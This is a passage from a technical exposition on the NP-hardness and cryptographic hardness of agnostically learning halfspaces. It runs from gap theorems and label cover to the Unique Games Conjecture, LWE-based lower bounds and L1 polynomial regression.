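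Approximation matters more than exactness for learning, because a learner can tolerate a small optimisation error τ, say 0.01. The two constructions in the proof show that, on the vertex cover datasets, a halfspace with at most r times the minimum number of mistakes yields a cover at most r times the smallest size, and conversely. A factor of 2 is easy to achieve. An algorithm can repeatedly pick an edge with no chosen end and choose both its ends, until every edge has a chosen end. The picked edges share no vertices, and any cover must contain an end of each, so the chosen set is at most twice the size of the smallest cover. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of theorems that an internal OpenAI model proved, includes a proof that every fixed factor below 2 is NP-hard to achieve. On other datasets, we can't expect to achieve even a factor of 2.

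### Counting correct answers and counting mistakes

A halfspace's correct answers and mistakes add up to n, the number of examples, so the halfspace with the most correct answers also makes the fewest mistakes. But how good an approximation is depends on which of the two we count. If the best halfspace makes 10 mistakes on 1,000 examples, one that makes 20 has twice the minimum number of mistakes but about 99% of the maximum number of correct answers. Researchers call the two versions of the problem maximum agreement and minimum disagreement.

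An approximation ratio of 1/2 is trivial when maximising agreements. A halfspace whose boundary lies beyond all the data gives every example the same label, and one of the two possible labels is right for at least half the examples. Minimising disagreements has no such trivial ratio, because the minimum can be close to zero.

In *The Hardness of Approximate Optima in Lattices, Codes, and Systems of Linear Equations* (1997), Arora, Babai, Stern and Sweedyk proved that approximating the minimum number of mistakes within any constant factor is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm that always stayed within 100 times the minimum, for example, could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. They also proved a result for factors that grow with the input size n, up to 2^(log^(0.5−ε) n) for any ε > 0. A polynomial-time algorithm that achieved such a factor could be used to solve every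 problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(log n), which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

Progress on agreements came in smaller steps, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues list. Amaldi and Kann showed that guaranteeing more than 261/262 of the maximum agreement is NP-hard. Ben-David, Eiron and Long lowered the fraction to 415/418 in 2003, and Bshouty and Burroughs lowered it to 84/85. Even this last result doesn't rule out an algorithm that always achieves 98.8% of the maximum agreement, which would be good enough for most purposes.

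These theorems also left open the case where some halfspace correctly classifies all but a tiny fraction of the examples. According to *Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Guruswami and Raghavendra, 2009), nobody knew a fast algorithm for finding a halfspace that was right on even 51% of the examples in this case, and nobody had ruled out a fast algorithm that reached 99.9%.

### The gap theorem

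Two groups settled the question independently in 2006. Guruswami and Raghavendra were one, and the other published its proof as Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006), in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*. Fix any two constants ε > 0 and δ > 0, however small. Given a set of labelled examples, it is NP-hard to tell apart these two cases:

- some halfspace is right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the examples;
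- no halfspace is right on more than a fraction ½ + δ of them.

Suppose a fast algorithm always found a halfspace that classified more than a ½ + δ fraction of the data correctly whenever some halfspace classified a 1 − ε fraction correctly. We could run it on the dataset and compute the fraction that the returned halfspace got right. A fraction above ½ + δ would mean we were in the first case, and any other result would mean the second. So finding such a halfspace is NP-hard too. With ε = δ = 0.01, finding a halfspace that fits more than 51% of the data is NP-hard even when some halfspace fits 99%.

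It is therefore NP-hard to guarantee an optimisation error of τ = 0.01, or even τ = 0.4. With ε = δ = 0.04, an algorithm that came within 0.4 of the minimum error would return a halfspace with error at most 0.44 in the first case, while every halfspace has error at least 0.46 in the second, so the algorithm would distinguish the two cases. The same reasoning works for any constant τ below 1/2.

The gap theorem also gives the constant-factor result for mistakes. For a factor of 10, set ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.1. An algorithm that made at most 10 times the minimum number of mistakes would have error at most 0.25 in the first case, and no halfspace has error below 0.4 in the second, so the algorithm could be used to tell the two cases apart. For agreements, the trivial ratio of 1/2 is the best that a fast algorithm can guarantee, unless P = NP.

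Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues prove the theorem through linear equations over the real numbers, and their route makes it easy to see where the ½ comes from. They first show that if some solution satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the equations in a system, it is still hard to find one that satisfies even a fraction ε. They then turn equations into halfspace constraints. An equation a·w = c can become two inequalities,

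a·w > c − η and a·w < c + η,

with a small tolerance η. Each inequality corresponds to one training example, with an extra coordinate to handle the constant. If w satisfies the equation, it satisfies both inequalities. If w misses by more than η, it satisfies exactly one of them, whichever side it misses on. The fraction of satisfied inequalities is therefore ½ plus half the fraction of equations that w satisfies to within η. This is nearly 1 when a good solution exists and barely above ½ when none does. Most of the labour goes into making sure that the bad systems fail by a wide margin, because an equation that w misses by less than η would still count as satisfied.

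The proof by Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues needs real-valued inputs, while Guruswami and Raghavendra's uses examples whose coordinates each take only two possible values. Under the stronger assumption that not all NP problems have quasi-polynomial algorithms, Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues also show that their result holds when ε and δ shrink slowly as the dataset grows.

### Label cover and a test for single coordinates

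Many later proofs start from a problem called label cover. An instance has a bipartite graph and a list of possible labels for the vertices on each side. Every edge has a rule that maps each label on one side to a label on the other. A labelling satisfies an edge if the edge's rule maps the label at one end to the label at the other.

For example, a logical formula gives a graph with clauses such as "a or b or not c" as the vertices on one side and variables as the vertices on the other. A clause's label is one of the seven true-or-false assignments to its three variables that make it true. A variable's label is true or false. The rule on the edge between a clause and a variable maps the clause's label to the value it gives that variable. Some labelling satisfies every edge exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true.

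*Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2010) starts from the theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish label cover instances where some labelling satisfies every edge from those where no labelling satisfies more than a small fraction of the edges. This fraction can be as small as we like if there are enough labels.

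The reduction from label cover to halfspace data gives the inputs one coordinate for each pair of a vertex and a label. A labelling then corresponds to a halfspace that puts weight only on the coordinates of the chosen labels. But a learner may return any halfspace, including one that spreads its weight over thousands of coordinates and matches no labelling. The examples must therefore be constructed so that no spread-out halfspace does better than chance.

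Bhattacharyya and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple way of generating examples for a single vertex with k labels:

1. Choose the label b of the example, +1 or −1, by a coin toss.
2. Choose a random set of "noisy" coordinates, including each of the k coordinates with probability ε.
3. Draw each noisy coordinate from a standard normal distribution, and set every other coordinate to bη, where η is a tiny positive number.

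With k = 10,000, ε = 1% and η = one millionth, a halfspace that uses a single coordinate is right whenever that coordinate isn't noisy and half the time when it is, so it is right 99.5% of the time. Another halfspace adds up all the coordinates. The sum includes about 9,900 copies of the signal bη, which total about 0.0099b, and about 100 noisy values, whose total has a standard deviation of about 10. The noise is so much larger than the signal that this halfspace is right only about 50.04% of the time.

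The argument for all halfspaces is similar. If the weight is spread out and η is small enough for the given k, the noisy set almost always contains coordinates with enough weight to mask the signal. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that any halfspace noticeably better than chance must have a coordinate with at least ε³/8 of the total squared weight. At most 8/ε³ coordinates can have a share that large. This limit is eight million when ε = 1%, but it does not grow with k.

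If each vertex has a list of at most L candidate labels, and the lists at the two ends of an edge contain a matching pair, then choosing a label at random from each list satisfies that edge with probability at least 1/L². If this holds for a constant fraction of the edges, some labelling satisfies a constant fraction of all edges. So if no labelling satisfies more than a much smaller fraction, no halfspace is noticeably better than chance.

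The remaining step is to make the lists match across edges, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues do with a technique called folding. They project all the examples onto a smaller subspace. Any part of w that points outside this subspace has no effect on the predictions, so every halfspace behaves as if its weights satisfied certain linear equations. They choose the subspace so that these equations relate the weights at neighbouring vertices according to the rules on the edges.

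### Allowing the learner to output more than a halfspace

*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) strengthens the gap theorem. It proves that, for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is right on a fraction ½ + ε of the examples, even when some monomial (a conjunction, as in the set cover reduction) is right on a fraction 1 − ε. This implies the earlier theorem, because every monomial is also a halfspace. It also implies the corresponding theorem for learning monomials by monomials and the same result for decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules more general than monomials but less general than halfspaces.

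Their proof also prevents spread-out halfspaces from succeeding, but differently. They draw the positive and negative examples from two distributions over 0/1 vectors that agree in all moments up to the fourth, including the averages and correlations between pairs of coordinates. When no single weight dominates, the distribution of the weighted sum w·x depends almost entirely on these low moments. The sum then has nearly the same distribution under both labels, so no threshold separates the two labels.

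Halfspaces with very uneven weights need separate treatment. In the halfspace that outputs +1 when 10¹⁰⁰x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0, x₂ has a negligible share of the weight, yet it determines the output whenever x₁ = 0. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues remove the largest weights one at a time until none of those left dominates the rest. They show that if this takes too many steps, all but the top few weights can be set to zero with hardly any effect on the predictions.

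The monomial theorem shows that the problem can be hard even without the tiny margins of the single-coordinate test, where the good halfspace has a margin of around one ten-millionth of the length of the inputs. A monomial on n binary variables is a halfspace with a margin of at least order 1/n on every example it gets right. If we could remove the examples it gets wrong, the Perceptron would succeed after order n² updates. When these examples remain and make up a constant fraction of the data, finding a halfspace that classifies even 51% of the data correctly is NP-hard. The theorem does not cover data whose margin stays fixed as the dimension grows.

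Another way to help the learner is to let it output something more flexible than a halfspace. A polynomial threshold function (PTF) of degree d outputs the sign of a degree-d polynomial in the inputs, which makes it a halfspace over the expanded features that solved the XOR example. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove two theorems about PTFs:

- For every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a degree-2 PTF that is right on a fraction ½ + ε of the examples, even when some halfspace is right on a fraction 1 − ε.
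- For every ε > 0 and every fixed degree d, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a degree-d PTF that is right on a fraction ½ + ε, even when some degree-d PTF is right on a fraction 1 − ε. This theorem assumes the Unique Games Conjecture.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues extended the degree-2 theorem to every fixed degree d. They proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish the case where some halfspace correctly classifies a fraction 1 − δ of the examples from the case where every degree-d PTF correctly classifies at most a fraction ½ + δ. The same holds if the learner may combine the outputs of a constant number of degree-d PTFs in any way.

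Folding is harder with polynomials because it constrains linear terms, and a polynomial can do well on the single-coordinate examples without them. For example, Y₁³(Y₂² + … + Y_k²) always has the sign of Y₁ or is zero, so it does as well as Y₁ on those examples, but Y₁ appears in it only as a cube. Bhattacharyya and colleagues address this by simultaneously testing a number of vertices much larger than the polynomial's degree. They then show that, for at least one of these vertices, a substantial part of the polynomial must be linear in that vertex's variables.

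Adding polynomial features of degree 2, 3 or 10 therefore does not make the worst case tractable, although it can help a great deal on a particular dataset. The theorem does not apply if the degree can grow with the dataset, because a polynomial of high enough degree fits any labels on distinct inputs. It also does not apply to a learner that may output any predictor. Daniely (2015) proves hardness for that case in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

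### The Unique Games Conjecture and its proof

Unique Games is the special case of label cover in which the rule on every edge is one-to-one, so the label at either end determines the label at the other. In a connected graph, it is therefore easy to check whether a labelling can satisfy every edge, by trying each label for one vertex and following the rules from edge to edge until they either label the whole graph consistently or produce a contradiction. As with halfspaces, the difficulty starts when a few constraints have to fail. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that this nearly perfect case is extremely hard. In the version that Diakonikolas and colleagues use, for every η > 0 and a large enough number k of labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where some labelling satisfies a fraction 1 − η of the edges from instances where no labelling satisfies more than a fraction 1/k^η.

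One-to-one rules simplify proofs about halfspaces because matching labels can share their noise. In a sketch for ordinary halfspaces, Diakonikolas and colleagues take an edge between u and v and put the same random numbers in matching coordinates of both. They then add a tiny signal, positive or negative according to the example's label, to all of u's coordinates, and extra noise to a few of them. A halfspace with weight 1 on a label of u and −1 on the matching label of v cancels the shared numbers and leaves the signal, unless the extra noise hits that coordinate. If the two labels don't match, the shared numbers don't cancel and they obscure the signal. For PTFs of degree d, they use the d-th powers of the shared numbers in u's coordinates, so that only a polynomial of the right degree can cancel them.

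The Unique Games Conjecture became a theorem in October 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a proof among several hundred results by an internal model. The *OpenAI Math Collection* states that for every fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, there is a deterministic polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula made of three-variable clauses, to Unique Games with a fixed number of labels. If the formula is satisfiable, some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the edges. Otherwise, no labelling satisfies more than a fraction δ. This is the original form of the conjecture, which is equivalent to the version with 1/k^η.

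According to Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the proof reuses much earlier work by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra, and adds a new way of encoding labels. The noise rarely changes the label that an honest encoding represents, but it disrupts other strategies. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz called the encoding "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" (quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). A formalisation in the proof checker Lean covers the full statement. The reduction takes polynomial time, but Xie notes that both the exponent and the number of labels grow like a tower of exponentials as the noise decreases. The reduction therefore provides little information about instances small enough for a computer to hold.

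The proof of the Unique Games conjecture changes little for learning. The theorem on degree-d PTFs originally depended on the conjecture, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues removed that dependence in 2017. They showed that even when some halfspace is right on a fraction 1 − ε of the examples, finding a degree-d PTF that is right on ½ + ε is NP-hard. Because every halfspace is also a PTF of degree d, for any d ≥ 1, the problem remains NP-hard when we know only that some degree-d PTF is right on 1 − ε. The Unique Games theorem gives a second proof of this. The gap theorem for halfspaces and the monomial theorem never used the conjecture.

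The effect is larger outside learning. Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP*, study MAX SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible. They note that a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (UGC) leaves P ≠ NP as the only assumption behind their result.

That assumption is still unproved, and every hardness result here depends on it or on a stronger one. Daniely's result for unrestricted predictors needs a stronger one. Results in which the approximation factor grows, or ε shrinks, with the size of the data need the stronger assumption that some NP problems have no quasi-polynomial algorithm. In October 2026 OpenAI published a disproof, with a formal version in Lean, of another common assumption in complexity theory, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that any algorithm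 for 3SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that such a disproof does not establish that P = NP. An NP-hard problem can have an algorithm that is faster than exponential but still far from polynomial, so finding the best halfspace may be easier than complexity theorists used to think but still intractable.

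## Why allowing any kind of predictor does not remove the difficulty

No fast algorithm can find the best halfspace on every vertex cover dataset unless P = NP, but predicting the labels is easy. A negative example has one coordinate equal to 1 and a positive example has two coordinates equal to ½, so the squares of the coordinates add up to 1 for negatives and ½ for positives. A predictor that outputs +1 whenever this sum is below ¾ makes no mistakes, but it does not help find a small vertex cover.

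An improper learner may output a predictor like this one, so the NP-hardness of ERM doesn't by itself imply that halfspaces are hard to learn. The theorems on polynomial threshold functions extend the hardness to some improper learners, but only those that output polynomial threshold functions of fixed degree.

Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, explain why the usual hardness argument fails when the learner may output a predictor outside H. The argument uses the error of a proper learner's output on a sample to determine whether any hypothesis in H fits the sample well. A predictor outside H can fit the sample even when nothing in H does, so a low error no longer shows that H contains a good hypothesis.

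Some classes really are hard for proper learners and easy for improper ones. One example is the class of formulas that join three conjunctions with "or", such as

(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f).

Deciding whether a formula of this form fits the data is NP-hard. But multiplying the formula out gives an equivalent list of eight clauses that must all hold: (a or c or e), (a or c or f) and so on. With n variables, there are only on the order of n³ such clauses, so a learner can treat each one as a new feature and keep those that every positive example satisfies. If some formula in the class fits the sample, the conjunction of the kept clauses fits it too, though it may not be equivalent to any formula in the class.

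A cleverer reduction from an NP-hard problem is unlikely to prove that improper learning is hard. As Daniely and colleagues recount, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that if many standard ways of constructing such a proof worked, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger complexity classes that most researchers believe to be distinct. The evidence that improper learning is hard therefore rests on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP.

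### Nobody can predict coin tosses

Most of these assumptions concern average-case hardness, which means that every fast algorithm fails on typical instances from some specified distribution, not just the worst ones. Cryptography needs average-case hardness because its keys are random, and Kearns and Valiant used cryptography to prove the first hardness results for improper learners. In their approach, each input is an encrypted message and its label is a hidden bit of that message. Anyone with the public key can produce such examples, so a learner that predicted the labels would break the encryption. For halfspaces, the early results from cryptographic and average-case assumptions ruled out matching opt but, as Daniely notes, did not rule out an error of 1.001 times opt.

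The 2013 method gets more out of the fact that no predictor of any form can predict coin tosses. Suppose a fast learner always achieves error below ½ − γ when some halfspace is right on all but a fraction η of the examples. We receive a sample of m examples, and either such a halfspace exists or the labels are independent coin tosses. To find out which:

1. Run the learner on examples drawn at random from the sample.
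2. Compute the error of its output on the whole sample.
3. Answer "structured" if this error is below ½ − γ, and "random" otherwise.

If a good halfspace exists, the learner's guarantee applies to random draws from the sample, so the answer is right. If the labels are coin tosses, the danger is that the learner memorises them, but a fast learner can't memorise a sample much larger than it has time to read. If it uses at most B bits, counting the examples it reads and its own random choices, it has at most 2^B possible outputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, each of them has error below ½ − γ on the sample with probability at most exp(−2γ²m). By the union bound, the probability that any of them does is at most

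2^B · exp(−2γ²m).

With B = 1 million, γ = 0.1 and m = 50 million, this is less than e^(−300,000). The argument is the same as the one that proves ERM's guarantee, but applied to the set of the learner's possible outputs instead of H.

So if no fast algorithm can tell structured samples from randomly labelled ones, even when the sample size is a high power of the dimension, no fast learner exists. NP-hardness doesn't establish this premise, because it only rules out a single fast algorithm that separates structured samples from all unstructured ones. Those include specially constructed samples such as the vertex cover data, which an improper learner may fit perfectly.

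### Refuting random formulas

Daniely and colleagues took their hard samples from random logical formulas. When a random formula has many more constraints than variables, no assignment of values to the variables does much better than a random guess. An algorithm refutes such formulas if it recognises this and never makes the same judgement about a formula that has a good assignment. Uriel Feige had conjectured that no fast algorithm refutes random 3SAT formulas whose number of constraints is a large constant times the number of variables. In 2013, Daniely and colleagues assumed something similar for a wide range of constraint types and for many more constraints. About a year later, Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer showed that this broader assumption was false.

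Daniely repaired the result for halfspaces by using a much better studied problem, K-XOR. Each variable is +1 or −1, and each constraint requires the product of K variables, some of them negated, to be +1. In a random formula with enough constraints, the best assignment satisfies only about half of them. The task is to tell such a formula from one where some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − η of its constraints. If η is zero, Gaussian elimination (the schoolbook method for solving linear equations) solves the task. For any constant η above zero, the best algorithms that Daniely cites need on the order of n^(K/2) constraints, where n is the number of variables.

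Daniely assumes that for some constants c > 0 and η < ½, and for every K, the task is hard with n^(c√K log K) constraints. The theorem is that, for every η > 0 and every a > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of at most

½ − 1/n^a

on n-dimensional inputs, even when opt is at most η and every coordinate is +1 or −1. So even if some halfspace errs on only one example in a million, no fast learner of any kind can guarantee an error of 49.9%. This also rules out an error within any constant factor of opt.

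Under a stronger assumption, in which K grows with n, the problem remains hard even when opt is as small as 2^(−(log n)^(1−ν)), for any ν > 0. This bound shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/log n but more slowly than any fixed power of 1/n. The hardness result can't be extended to much smaller values of opt, because the best algorithm that Daniely cites beats chance once opt is at most about (log n)/n.

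The proof treats each constraint as an input with the label +1. It then chooses half of the constraints at random, negates one literal in each, and changes their labels to −1. An assignment that satisfied most of the original constraints now predicts most of the labels. If the formula was random, the labels are random and independent of the inputs.

An assignment predicts a label by multiplying K signs, which no halfspace can do directly. But the product depends only on how many of the signs are negative, and so only on their sum. For K = 10,000 random signs, the sum lies between −300 and 300 about 99.7% of the time. The sum is always even, so it has 301 possible values in this range, and a polynomial of degree 300 can give the right product at all of them. As in the XOR example, this polynomial becomes a halfspace over expanded features. The expansion has roughly n^300 features, while the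 known refutation algorithms need about n^5,000 constraints, more than the sixteenth power of the number of features. This power grows with K, so a sample can be larger than any given polynomial-time learner can read and still be too small for those algorithms.

The signs must look nearly random under every assignment, so the reduction first checks that each small set of literals appears about as often as it would in a random formula. A formula that fails this check can't be random, so the test ends there. Daniely extends the theorem to data where the good halfspace has a margin of at least 1/n^b, for some constant b, on all but a fraction η of the examples.

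### Learning with errors

Lattice problems give stronger evidence, because some random problems are at least as hard as the worst cases of lattice problems. A lattice is the set of all combinations of n basis vectors with whole-number coefficients. The shortest vector problem is to find the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, and the approximate version is to find a nonzero vector that is longer by at most a given factor. No known polynomial-time algorithm comes close to achieving a factor that is a fixed power of n.

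The link to random problems is learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. There is a secret vector s of n integers modulo q, meaning that only remainders after division by q count. Each sample contains a random vector x and the number

y = x·s + z modulo q,

where z is a small random error. The task is to tell such samples from ones in which y is uniformly random and has nothing to do with x. For example, if q = 17, s = (3, 5) and x = (4, 2), then x·s = 22, which is 5 modulo 17, and an error of 1 makes y = 6. Without errors, Gaussian elimination would find s from about n samples. With errors, the elimination steps add them up until they drown the signal. Regev proved that an efficient solver for LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate lattice problems in the worst case. Chris Peikert later proved a version for ordinary computers.

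Continuous LWE is better suited to halfspaces. The input x is a standard Gaussian vector, s is a secret direction of length 1, and the sample reports

y′ = s·x + z modulo T,

where T is a small real number and the error z is much smaller still. The number y′ indicates where x lies within a repeating pattern along s, but not which repetition it is in.

Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, turns this into a learning problem. Inputs with y′ close to 0 lie on thin, evenly spaced slabs perpendicular to s and get the label +1. Inputs with y′ close to T/2 lie on slabs halfway between these and get the label −1. Without s, no fast algorithm can tell either group from ordinary Gaussian data, so the labels look like coin tosses. But a polynomial in s·x that changes sign between neighbouring slabs predicts nearly all the labels. It can be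 wrong on slabs far from the origin, because they contain hardly any data. Expanding the features turns the polynomial into a halfspace in a much higher dimension M.

The theorem reaches nearly the same conclusion as Daniely's from an unrelated assumption, that approximating short lattice vectors is hard in the worst case. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves error ½ − 1/M^a for any fixed a, even when opt is as small as exp(−(log M)^(1−c)) for a constant c between 0 and 1. The lattice problems must take nearly exponential time in the original dimension n, because n is only slightly more than log M and the theorem rules out algorithms that run in time polynomial in M.

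### Gaussian inputs with striped labels

The hard inputs so far come from expanded features and look nothing like ordinary measurements. The problem is easier when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and only the labels are arbitrary. In that case, an improper algorithm described in the next section gets within ε of opt in time n^(O(1/ε²)). This is polynomial for any fixed ε, but the exponent is of order 10,000 when ε = 0.01.

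Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023) prove in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* that this exponent is close to the best possible if LWE is hard. They take continuous LWE samples, keep the inputs, and replace y′ with the label +1 if it is at most T/2 and −1 otherwise. Apart from a little noise, the labels then alternate in stripes of width T/2 perpendicular to s. If the samples are random instead, y′ is uniform and each label is a fair coin toss, so every predictor has error exactly ½.

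With striped labels, some halfspace does slightly better. To prove it, Diakonikolas and colleagues compare two:

- h₁ outputs +1 when s·x ≥ T/6;
- h₂ outputs +1 when s·x ≤ T/3.

The two halfspaces both output +1 in the strip where s·x lies between T/6 and T/3, and give opposite answers everywhere else. Exactly one of them is therefore wrong on each input outside the strip. Both are nearly always right inside it, because the strip lies well within a positive stripe. Their errors add up to slightly more than 1 minus the strip's probability, so at least one of them has an error below ½. With T = 0.1 and negligible noise, the strip contains about 0.67% of the inputs, and the better halfspace has error at most about 49.67%.

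An advantage this small would have no practical use, but it is enough for the reduction. A learner whose error exceeds opt by at most a small fraction of T will get noticeably below ½ on the striped labels, which it can't do on coin-toss labels, so it solves continuous LWE.

The width of the stripes determines the running-time bound. Wide stripes give the halfspace a larger advantage, but they also make the secret direction easier to find. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that with T of order 1/√(k log n), finding out whether stripes exist takes more than n^(k^β) steps for every β < 1. (Here k can range from a small power of log n to a constant fraction of n.) To defeat a learner with accuracy ε, T must be of order ε, which means that k is about 1/(ε² log n). The learner therefore needs more than

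n^((1/(ε² log n))^β)

steps, up to constants in the exponent. Since β can be as close to 1 as we like, this nearly matches n^(O(1/ε²)), except for the factor log n. The previous bound, by Klivans and Kothari, was n^(Ω(log(1/ε))), under an assumption about noisy XORs of a few variables. At ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is less than 5.

Tiegel independently proved a similar bound for Gaussian inputs, with an exponent of order 1/(ε^(2−β) log(1/ε)) for any β > 0.

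Both halfspaces in the proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues have nonzero thresholds, so the proof leaves open whether learning is easier when the benchmark contains only homogeneous halfspaces. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that it isn't, at least in this respect. Huang and Juba use the same labels and prove that the sign of s·x predicts them better than chance. The first stripe on the positive side of the origin has label +1. The Gaussian density falls with distance from the origin, so each positive stripe on that side contains slightly more data than the negative stripe after it. On the other side, the labels and the sign of s·x are both reversed, so the advantage there is the same. The advantages add up to about T/10 when the noise is negligible, so the error is about 49% when T = 0.1.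 For the full proof, Huang and Juba write the alternating labels as a sum of sine waves and show that the slowest wave alone gives an advantage proportional to T.

It follows that in d dimensions no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of

opt + 1/(log d)^(1/2+c)

for any constant c > 0, if LWE takes nearly exponential time. The logarithm grows slowly. With d equal to one million and c = 0.1, the added term would be about 0.2, but the theorem is asymptotic and has unspecified constants, so it doesn't imply that an accuracy of 0.2 is out of reach in a million dimensions.

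In these hard cases opt is close to ½, so for Gaussian inputs the bounds do not rule out fast algorithms whose error is a constant times opt.

### Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms

One can prove lower bounds for statistical query (SQ) algorithms without assuming that any problem is hard. An SQ algorithm chooses a bounded function of an example and its label, and receives the function's average over the distribution to within a tolerance that the algorithm sets. It never sees individual examples. Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so a very small tolerance corresponds to a very large sample.

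For Gaussian inputs in M dimensions, Tiegel cites a result that any SQ algorithm reaching error opt + ε needs either 2^(M^Ω(1)) queries or at least one query with tolerance M^(−Ω(1/ε²)). When the inputs are unrestricted, Daniely proves that no efficient SQ algorithm can guarantee an error of ½ − 1/n^a, even with a margin and opt as small as 2^(−(log n)^(1−ν)).

The SQ bounds apply to a large share of the methods in use, including polynomial regression and, in effect, most versions of gradient descent. They don't apply to algorithms that combine individual examples exactly, such as Gaussian elimination. With noiseless labels, Gaussian elimination quickly finds which variables enter an unknown XOR, while SQ algorithms need exponentially many queries or exponentially small tolerances. The SQ bounds alone therefore don't rule out an algebraic algorithm that learns halfspaces quickly. The LWE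 bounds do, provided that LWE is hard.

### The assumptions in late 2026

The 2013 assumption turned out to be false, which is a reason to be cautious about assumptions on random formulas. Daniely supports the K-XOR assumption by citing proofs that several large families of algorithms fail, but these proofs, like the SQ bounds, don't rule out other algorithms. Tiegel's theorem bases the conclusion about halfspaces on lattice problems instead, so the conclusion would lose its support only if both K-XOR and the lattice problems were easier than expected.

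Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that LWE takes more than 2^(n^β) steps for every β < 1. The fastest known algorithms for the underlying lattice problems take exponential time. In *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2026), Peikert describes three papers, at least some of which used AI, that lowered the proven time for finding an exact shortest vector from about 2^n to about 2^(0.7n). This was the first improvement in 11 years, but the new time is still exponential, so it is consistent with the assumption.

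A related problem, the closest vector problem, is to find the lattice point nearest to a given target. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced a proof by OpenAI's model that approximating the distance to that point is NP-hard even within a factor of n^(1/400). Within weeks, Song's *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within n^{1/2-ε} and Binary Nearest Codeword* (2026) raised the factor to n^(1/2−ε) for every fixed ε > 0.

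Neither result reaches the range that LWE relies on. Peikert says that cryptography uses factors of around n, n^1.5 or n² for the shortest vector problem and similar problems. In dimension 1,000, n^(1/400) is about 1.02 and √n is about 32, but n^1.5 is about 32,000. The gap is unlikely to close. Song explains that for factors above a constant times √n, both "yes" and "no" answers to the closest vector problem have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. If the problem were NP-hard at such a factor, every NP problem would have short proofs of its "no" answers, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Peikert finds the new results mildly reassuring, since the best polynomial-time algorithms only achieve factors that are nearly exponential in n.

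Two claimed quantum attacks would have mattered much more. A 2024 preprint, described at the time in Aaronson's *That IACR preprint*, claimed a fast quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vector within a factor of about n^4.5, but its analysis was wrong. An August 2026 preprint claimed to reach the factors that LWE-based encryption depends on. Experts soon found serious errors in the proof, and fprox added the answer "No!" to the title of *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*. The learning bounds assume that ordinary computers cannot solve LWE efficiently, and even a correct quantum attack would have left that question open.

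In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies say that these weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, whose main encryption scheme rests on a structured form of LWE. They also say that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, but do not describe those papers' findings. The statement supports LWE's security only indirectly, because a standard can be safe at its particular key sizes even if the assumption about nearly exponential time is false.

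Disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not be enough to refute the assumption that LWE is hard, either. Writing an LWE problem of dimension n as a 3SAT formula in the obvious way takes on the order of n² variables or more. A 3SAT algorithm only slightly faster than exponential in the number of variables would therefore be slower on LWE than existing attacks. To refute the assumption this way, a 3SAT algorithm would need a running time below 2^(N^δ) for some δ < ½, where N is the number of variables.

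## Algorithms that match the best halfspace, and what they cost

When the inputs are Gaussian, a learner can get within ε of opt by fitting a polynomial to the labels. This takes time d^(O(1/ε²)), where d is the number of input coordinates, and the lower bounds from LWE suggest that no learner can reach this error much faster. Other algorithms are faster or work on less well-behaved data, but they guarantee error only relative to a weaker benchmark than opt or assume more about the noise.

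### Fitting a polynomial to the labels

Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, introduced the algorithm, which goes by the name of L1 polynomial regression. It works as follows:

1. Expand every input into all products of its coordinates up to some degree r, as in the XOR example.
2. Find the polynomial p of degree at most r with the smallest average absolute error |p(x) − y| on the training examples.
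3. Output the classifier sign(p(x) − t), where t is the threshold between −1 and 1 that gives the fewest training mistakes.

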